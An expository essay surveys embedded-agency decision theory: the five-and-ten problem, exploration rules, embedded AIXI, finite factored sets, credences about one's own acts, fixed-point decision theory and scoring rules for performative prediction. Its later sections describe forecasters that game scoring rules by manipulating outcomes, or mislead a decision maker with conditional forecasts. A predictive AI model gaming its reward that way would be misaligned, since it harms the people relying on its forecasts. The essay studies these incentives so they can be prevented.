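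Agents that rely on proofs can do worse and take the $5. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that looks for a proof of what it would get from each bill. It takes the $5 if it proves that the $5 is worth more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If S had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. S would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement about something that doesn't happen counts as true. So the agent can prove that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. Given enough time, the agent therefore proves S and takes the $5.

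An agent can avoid the 0/0 by never being quite certain what it will do, but the resulting conditional probability need not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects turning right to go badly.

Deliberately trying each action now and then works better, since the agent sees what actually happens. In a talk in 2020, Garrabrant showed how an agent can do this by consulting a logical inductor's predictions of its own behaviour. In his example, going left always wins and going right wins half the time. With some small number ε, such as 0.01, the agent follows these rules on each round:

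1. If your credence that you will go left is below ε, go left.
2. If your credence that you will go right is below ε, go right.
3. Otherwise, go whichever way gives you the higher credence of winning, conditional on going that way.

With only the third rule, the agent might go right forever. It could believe that going left always loses, and no trader could profit by correcting it, because bets on what happens if it goes left would never be settled. The first rule prevents this in the same way as the 80-cent sentence. If the agent never went left, its credence that it would go left would drop below ε, and it would go left. So it learns that left always wins, and ends up going left with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, it wins 99.5% of the time.

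Here a credence about one's own action is meaningful and useful, which counts against Garrabrant's suspicion that such credences are a type error. However, the agent must keep making deliberate mistakes indefinitely at a small rate, ε, and Garrabrant agreed with a listener that the extra rules were "awful". Shrinking ε over time by a simple formula doesn't work, because the agent could then fail to explore on some sparse but easily described set of days.

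Even unlimited exploration can mislead. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might benefit the applicant, since the interviewer may not be able to predict it or may dismiss it as a one-off. But an applicant with a policy of stealing would not get the job. Exploring shows the results of taking an action unpredictably, which may differ from the results of taking it routinely.

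### Agents that predict their own actions

Recent work has added credences about the agent's own actions to AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. The original AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Like Alexei, it predicts its observations but treats its actions as coming from outside the world.

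Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, tried the most direct change, predicting actions and observations together as one sequence. They tested the resulting agent in a world where each observation repeats the last action. For some sequences of actions, its credence in the correct next observation never converges to 1. The agent's credences need not sum to 1, and rescaling them so that they do lets it learn any deterministic environment. These results assume an adversary picks the actions, and the agent's own choices might never cause the failure.

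Reflective oracles remove the difficulty more thoroughly. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proved that a predictor built on a reflective oracle learns partial patterns, such as every second bit repeating the bit before it, even when the other bits follow no computable rule. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles for Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain of its own strategy as it makes each move.

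*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) contains the result closest to Garrabrant's thesis. Its agents have credences about whole universes, each of which includes the agent and its actions. If an agent starts with some credence in the true universe, its predictions converge to the truth, including its predictions of its own behaviour. But the agent's initial credences help determine how it acts, so changing them changes which universe is the true one. Garrabrant was worried about this dependence. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct initial credences that still give some credence to the true universe.

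So a Bayesian can, in principle, have accurate credences about its own actions, but this takes unlimited computing power and doesn't fully solve the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the 0/0 by requiring every possible history to have a probability above zero, which one can ensure by including a universe where everything happens at random. Suppose you give 99% credence to universes where you always go left and 1% to the random one. If you consider going right, you must conclude that you are in the random universe and that anything might follow, as in the cosmic-ray problem.

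### Before and after

All of this assumes we can say which facts come before an agent's decision and which come after. In a 2021 post, Garrabrant tried to preserve that ordering despite the loops that decision problems seem to create. For Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant proposed that an abstract model of your action comes before the predictor fills the boxes, and the physical action comes after. A rough version of a thing and a detailed version of it could then come at different points in logical time.

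Bayesian networks don't handle this well. The detailed version fully determines the rough one, so the natural arrow runs from detailed to rough, but Garrabrant needs the rough version to come first. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, replaced the arrows with a structure that describes each possible world by a list of independent choices, called factors, much as coordinates describe a point. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. One variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's, and two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no factors. Garrabrant proved that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third under every probability distribution that makes the factors independent.

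This can reveal an order in time from statistics alone. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a message reports the result correctly 90% of the time whichever way it lands. The message's correctness is independent of the coin but not of the message, since "heads" messages are correct 93% of the time and "tails" messages 86%. If the independence is no coincidence, the coin and the message's correctness have separate histories. The message and its correctness together determine the coin, so everything in the coin's history must also be in the message's history. By the same reasoning, the message's history must also contain everything in the history of its correctness. The message's history is therefore larger than the coin's, and the coin came first. This inference uses variables that determine one another, which Pearl's methods handle badly.

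*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) develops the approach into an alternative to causal graphs that covers both chance and deterministic relations at every level of abstraction. This supplies some of the language that Garrabrant's solution to Newcomb's problem needs, but it doesn't yet specify which abstract model of your decision the predictor depends on, or how an agent could discover this. In the 2021 post, Garrabrant deliberately set aside the questions of where logical time comes from and how to learn it. They can't easily be answered with statistics for a single deterministic computation, because it gives the same output every time.

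## What should an agent use for the facts it controls?

In the 2018 post, Garrabrant proposed nothing to replace Bayesian probability for facts downstream of the agent. Some philosophers had already argued that you should have no credences about your own choices. Garrabrant's idea, which others wrote up, was to choose among self-fulfilling credences. Researchers who study forecasting have instead kept ordinary credences and changed the rules for rewarding accuracy.

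### Doing without credences

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that a model of a decision must not contain the decision maker's probabilities for the available acts. He thought such probabilities would be useless because you choose by considering what each act would lead to and how much you would like the result. You then pick the act you like most, regardless of how likely you were to pick it.

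He also argued that the bets a person will accept reveal their credences, except when the bets are on their own acts. The philosopher Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs this argument with numbers. Suppose you are ordering wine, and white is worth $4 more to you than red. If a bet costs $10 and pays $15 if you order red, winning would gain you $5, which is more than $4, so you should take the bet and order red. If the bet costs $4 and pays $6, you would gain only $2, so you should refuse it and order white. But the price is two-thirds of the prize in both cases, so if your bets revealed a credence that you would order red, you would accept both when it was above 2/3 and refuse both when it was below.

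Rabinowicz objects that this assumes you are certain to order red once you have taken the bet. If you have any doubt, you might lose the $10, so the price matters as well as the gain. We can repair the argument by assuming only that the offer makes you more likely to order red. Your response to the offer then can't measure the credence you had before it. But the same is true of a bet on what you will order next week, and few people would accept that you can't have credences about that. Rabinowicz concludes that bets don't always reveal credences.

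Isaac Levi gave a different betting argument, which he restated and defended in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose you prefer white, and a bet pays $10 if you order it. You should be willing to pay up to $10 for the bet, because you can take it and then order white. If credences are betting rates, you must be certain that you will order white. Levi also holds that something you are certain you won't do is not an option for you, so white is your only option and the principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, he says you should not assign probabilities to your options while you deliberate. He allows that such credences could be coherent, but thinks they would be useless for deciding.

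Rabinowicz replies that being willing to do two things together doesn't make you willing to do one of them alone. A driver stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but not to accelerate without being sure of swerving. Levi answers that taking the bet and ordering white is a single option, and that if you doubt you would carry it out, you don't control it.

Hájek gives a simpler reply in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. You can be certain that you will choose rationally without yet knowing which choice is rational, and you deliberate to find out. Being certain that you will order white wine also doesn't make you unable to order red. Hájek adds that the ban would make your credences vanish when you start deliberating and reappear when you stop, although neither change is a response to evidence. And if you are deciding between job offers from two universities and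 one raises its offer by $10,000, it is natural to think you have become more likely to accept that offer.

Spohn pointed out that the ban on credences about your own acts extends to any event whose probability depends on what you do, which brings it closer to Garrabrant's claim about everything downstream. In the umbrella example, your credence in getting home dry was 0.97 if you carried the umbrella and 0.37 if you didn't. If you also had an overall credence of 0.67 in getting home dry, your credence in carrying the umbrella would have to be (0.67 − 0.37) / (0.97 − 0.37), or 0.5. You can't have that credence under the ban, so you can't have the overall one either. The ban even covers some facts you don't influence. If you are sure that your twin will choose as you do, as in one of Hájek's examples, you can't have a credence about your twin's choice.

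The agent can keep the conditional credences, 0.97 and 0.37. *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012) describes decision models that contain only these, with a separate set of probabilities for each course of action and no arrows leading into the act. These are enough to calculate expected utility, so the agent loses little from the ban for a fact like getting home dry.

Conditioning on acts is not enough when a fact depends on your state of mind. In the toxin puzzle, a scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan shows by midnight that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money even if you don't drink it. By noon, drinking can only hurt you, so it seems you can't intend to do it. Spohn suggests treating the decision as what you control, provided you make it before midnight and don't reconsider. That decision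 causes both the scan result and the drinking, so deciding to drink leaves you better off.

This approach doesn't help with X, the sentence that is true exactly when you give it a credence below 1/2, because the state of mind that matters is the credence itself. Having no credence in X doesn't help for long either. X is then false, because you haven't given it a credence below 1/2, but if you notice this and become confident that X is false, you make it true.

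Credences about your own acts can also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that they can save you from spending time on options you are unlikely to take, and that they explain why some decisions are unstable. Suppose Death, who is good at predicting you, is waiting in one of two cities. The more confident you become that you will go to one city, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the more reason you have to go to the other. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) studies models in which credences about acts keep moving towards whichever act currently looks better. If the two cities are otherwise alike, only a credence of 1/2 gives you no reason to prefer one over the other.

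James Joyce argues in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007) that your beliefs about what you are about to do are so closely tied to the causes of your doing it that you are free to believe what you want about it. If he is right, several beliefs could each turn out to be correct, and you need some way to choose between them.

### Choosing a credence that makes itself true

Garrabrant's idea for choosing between beliefs about facts the agent controls appeared in another writer's 2018 post. Abram Demski later developed it as fixed-point decision theory (FixDT). You start with a function f rather than a credence, where f(p) is the chance the fact would have if your credence in it were p. If your beliefs don't affect the fact, f is constant, so for a fair coin f(p) is always 0.5. A credence p is a fixed point if f(p) = p, which means it is still accurate once you hold it. Under FixDT,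 you consider only fixed points and choose the one with the highest expected utility.

X has no fixed point because its f is 1 for every p below 1/2 and 0 from 1/2 upwards, so it jumps over the line where f(p) = p. A continuous f must meet that line somewhere, because its graph starts on or above the line (f(0) is at least 0) and ends on or below it (f(1) is at most 1). Brouwer's theorem extends this result to credences about several facts at once. Demski defends assuming continuity by treating f as the agent's own view of its influence, and continuity as a limit on how precisely the agent knows itself. A continuous approximation to X falls steeply from 1 to 0 around 1/2 and has a fixed point there.

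Picking the credence with the best effects can fail if that credence is not a fixed point. Suppose confidence makes you lazy, so that if your credence in passing an exam is p, your chance of passing is 1 − p. The only fixed point is 1/2. A credence of 0 would guarantee that you pass, but if you adopt it for that reason, you actually expect to pass, and that certainty would make you fail.

When there are several fixed points, you can believe whichever one you would like to be true without being wrong. For example, a pill that you know is a placebo might cure you if you believed it would, and fail if you believed it wouldn't. Either belief would then be correct, so you may as well believe that the pill will work.

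The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a more extreme case, called Leap, in 2013. Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence is a fixed point, as in Carr's handstand case. Certainty of success and certainty of failure are equally accurate. Under FixDT, if Bob wants to reach the other side, he should be certain that he will, whereas Carr would let him stay unsure.

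FixDT can treat acts in the same way. Suppose you perform each act with the probability you assign to it. Then any probabilities you assign to your acts are a fixed point, and choosing the best fixed point amounts to choosing the best act. Credences about acts determine the decision in FixDT, whereas Spohn removed them from it. Demski imagines a robot whose motor responds directly to the robot's credence that the motor will run. The robot wouldn't need a built-in list of actions, but it would have to learn which parts of the world respond to its credences.

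Demski argues informally that this can't always work. Suppose p is the robot's credence that the motor will run. The motor's controller draws three random signals, each "on" with probability p, and follows the majority. The motor then runs with probability f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, which has fixed points at 0, 1/2 and 1. If the robot's credence is 0.6, the motor runs 65% of the time. If the robot corrects its credence to 0.65, the motor runs 72% of the time. Repeated corrections take any credence above 1/2 towards 1 and any credence below 1/2 towards 0, so they lead away from the fixed point at 1/2.

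The robot sees whether the motor runs, but not f(p) itself. It can give more weight to hypotheses about f that would have moved its credence in the right direction. At a credence of 0.95, the motor runs 99% of the time, which favours hypotheses that push the credence up to 1. At 0.52, it runs 53% of the time, which counts against hypotheses that pull the credence back to 1/2. The robot can therefore learn the attracting points, 0 and 1, but not the repelling point, 1/2. With other wiring, 1/2 could attract and 0 and 1 could repel, and the robot would never learn to switch its motor fully on or off.

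A false hypothesis can also keep the robot from finding an attracting point. Suppose the robot averages the predictions of two equally weighted hypotheses, the true f and a false one under which the chance is p/2. At a credence of 1, the true hypothesis predicts 1 and the false one predicts 0.5, for an average of 0.75. So 1 is no longer a fixed point of the averaged prediction, and the only one left is 0. At 0 the motor never runs, as both hypotheses predict, so the false one never loses weight and the robot never learns that it could have run the motor.

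Commenters on Demski's post were less pessimistic. One saw nothing wrong with using only attracting points, and sketched how an agent facing a fair coin and a device it controls could learn which was which. Another pointed out that nobody blames a decision theory for failing to find out whether some arbitrary act, such as a handstand under a full moon, would create utopia. This commenter also suggested exploring. If the robot believes that credences are pushed outwards from some region on every side, the region must contain a repelling point, which the robot can try.

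Demski replied that exploring can't confirm a fixed point the robot doesn't already believe in unless the robot holds credences that FixDT forbids. He added that a hypothesis gains nothing on average by keeping the robot at a repelling point, and would eventually lose its influence. The commenter objected that if the robot held the true fixed point, any hypothesis inconsistent with it would make a wrong prediction. That is correct in the motor example, where holding a credence of 1 would quickly show that the hypothesis is false. But the robot would have to hold that credence while expecting the motor to run only 75% of the time. Exploration has a similar drawback in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent must sometimes choose an action it thinks is worse.

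An attracting point can also be a bad one. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs. Its forecasts cause some of the runs, and each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast. If the network raises its forecasts to make them accurate, it causes still more runs. It could cut every forecast by 10% to reduce the number of runs, but its forecasts would no longer be honest, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

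### Rewarding accurate forecasts

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can make matters worse. Suppose a forecaster publishes a credence p that a bank will fail, and nervous depositors make the chance of failure 0.2 + 0.6p. The forecast equals the true chance only when p = 0.5. If the chance of failure is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the true chance.

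An honest forecast of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, all of it from unpredictability. A forecast of 1 raises the chance of failure to 0.8, so the expected error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. A forecast of 0 lowers the chance to 0.2 and has the same expected error. In general the expected error is 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p), so the honest forecast has the highest expected error. The forecaster also has no reason to prefer 0 to 1, though a forecast of 1 makes the bank four times as likely to fail.

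Proper scoring rules were designed for events the forecaster can't influence. The computer scientist John McCarthy made this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that without this assumption, proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem.

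*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves limits on how inaccurate the best-scoring forecasts can be. It also shows that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecaster's influence is bounded, some scoring rules bring the best-scoring forecast as close as you like to a fixed point. In the bank example, one can use a rule that is proper for any positive k and pays the forecaster in proportion to eᵏᵖ(1 + k(1 − p)) if the bank fails and eᵏᵖ(1 − kp) if it survives. The best-scoring forecast is then 0.5 + 1.5/k, which is 0.65 if k is 10 and 0.515 if k is 100. A larger k increases what the forecaster loses by misreporting the chance, relative to what it can gain by shifting it. For questions with more than two possible outcomes, the paper proves that no scoring rule can in general bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily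 close to a fixed point.

They also considered performatively stable forecasts, which would score best if the chance stayed where the forecast had put it. A forecast of 1 is not stable, because it makes the chance 0.8, and 0.8 would then be a better forecast. Under a strictly proper rule, only fixed points are stable. Suppose a forecaster covers many such banks and uses the previous month's failure rate as each month's forecast. Starting from 1, the forecasts go to 0.8, 0.68, 0.61 and on towards 0.5. This resembles Konek and Levinstein's proposal to rate credences while ignoring the effects of holding them. It works only if the forecaster ignores those effects, and someone paid for overall accuracy has a reason not to.

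Another approach is to ask for forecasts conditional on each action, like the conditional credences that Spohn keeps. Suppose a government is deciding whether to guarantee the bank's deposits, and asks how likely the bank is to fail with and without a guarantee. If the forecasts affect the bank only through the government's decision, they change neither chance. But the government will never see what would have happened under the option it rejects, so a forecaster can make one option look bad, without being found out, to steer the government towards the option whose result is easier to predict.

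*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) reviews earlier work on this problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker can't in general use conditional forecasts to take the best action. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that one can get accurate forecasts by choosing at random, with some chance of taking every action, which means sometimes taking a bad action on purpose. *Joint Scoring Rules* instead proposes zero-sum competition between forecasters. If each forecaster's reward is their own score minus a rival's, making the outcome easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by it.

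Rewarding accuracy still can't settle a case like Leap. If a bank's chance of failing equalled the published forecast, every forecast would be honest, and the forecaster would in effect decide whether the bank failed. In such cases, Demski's news network has a policy of choosing the honest forecast that leads to the fewest bank runs. This is FixDT's rule, with the network's preferences as the utility function.
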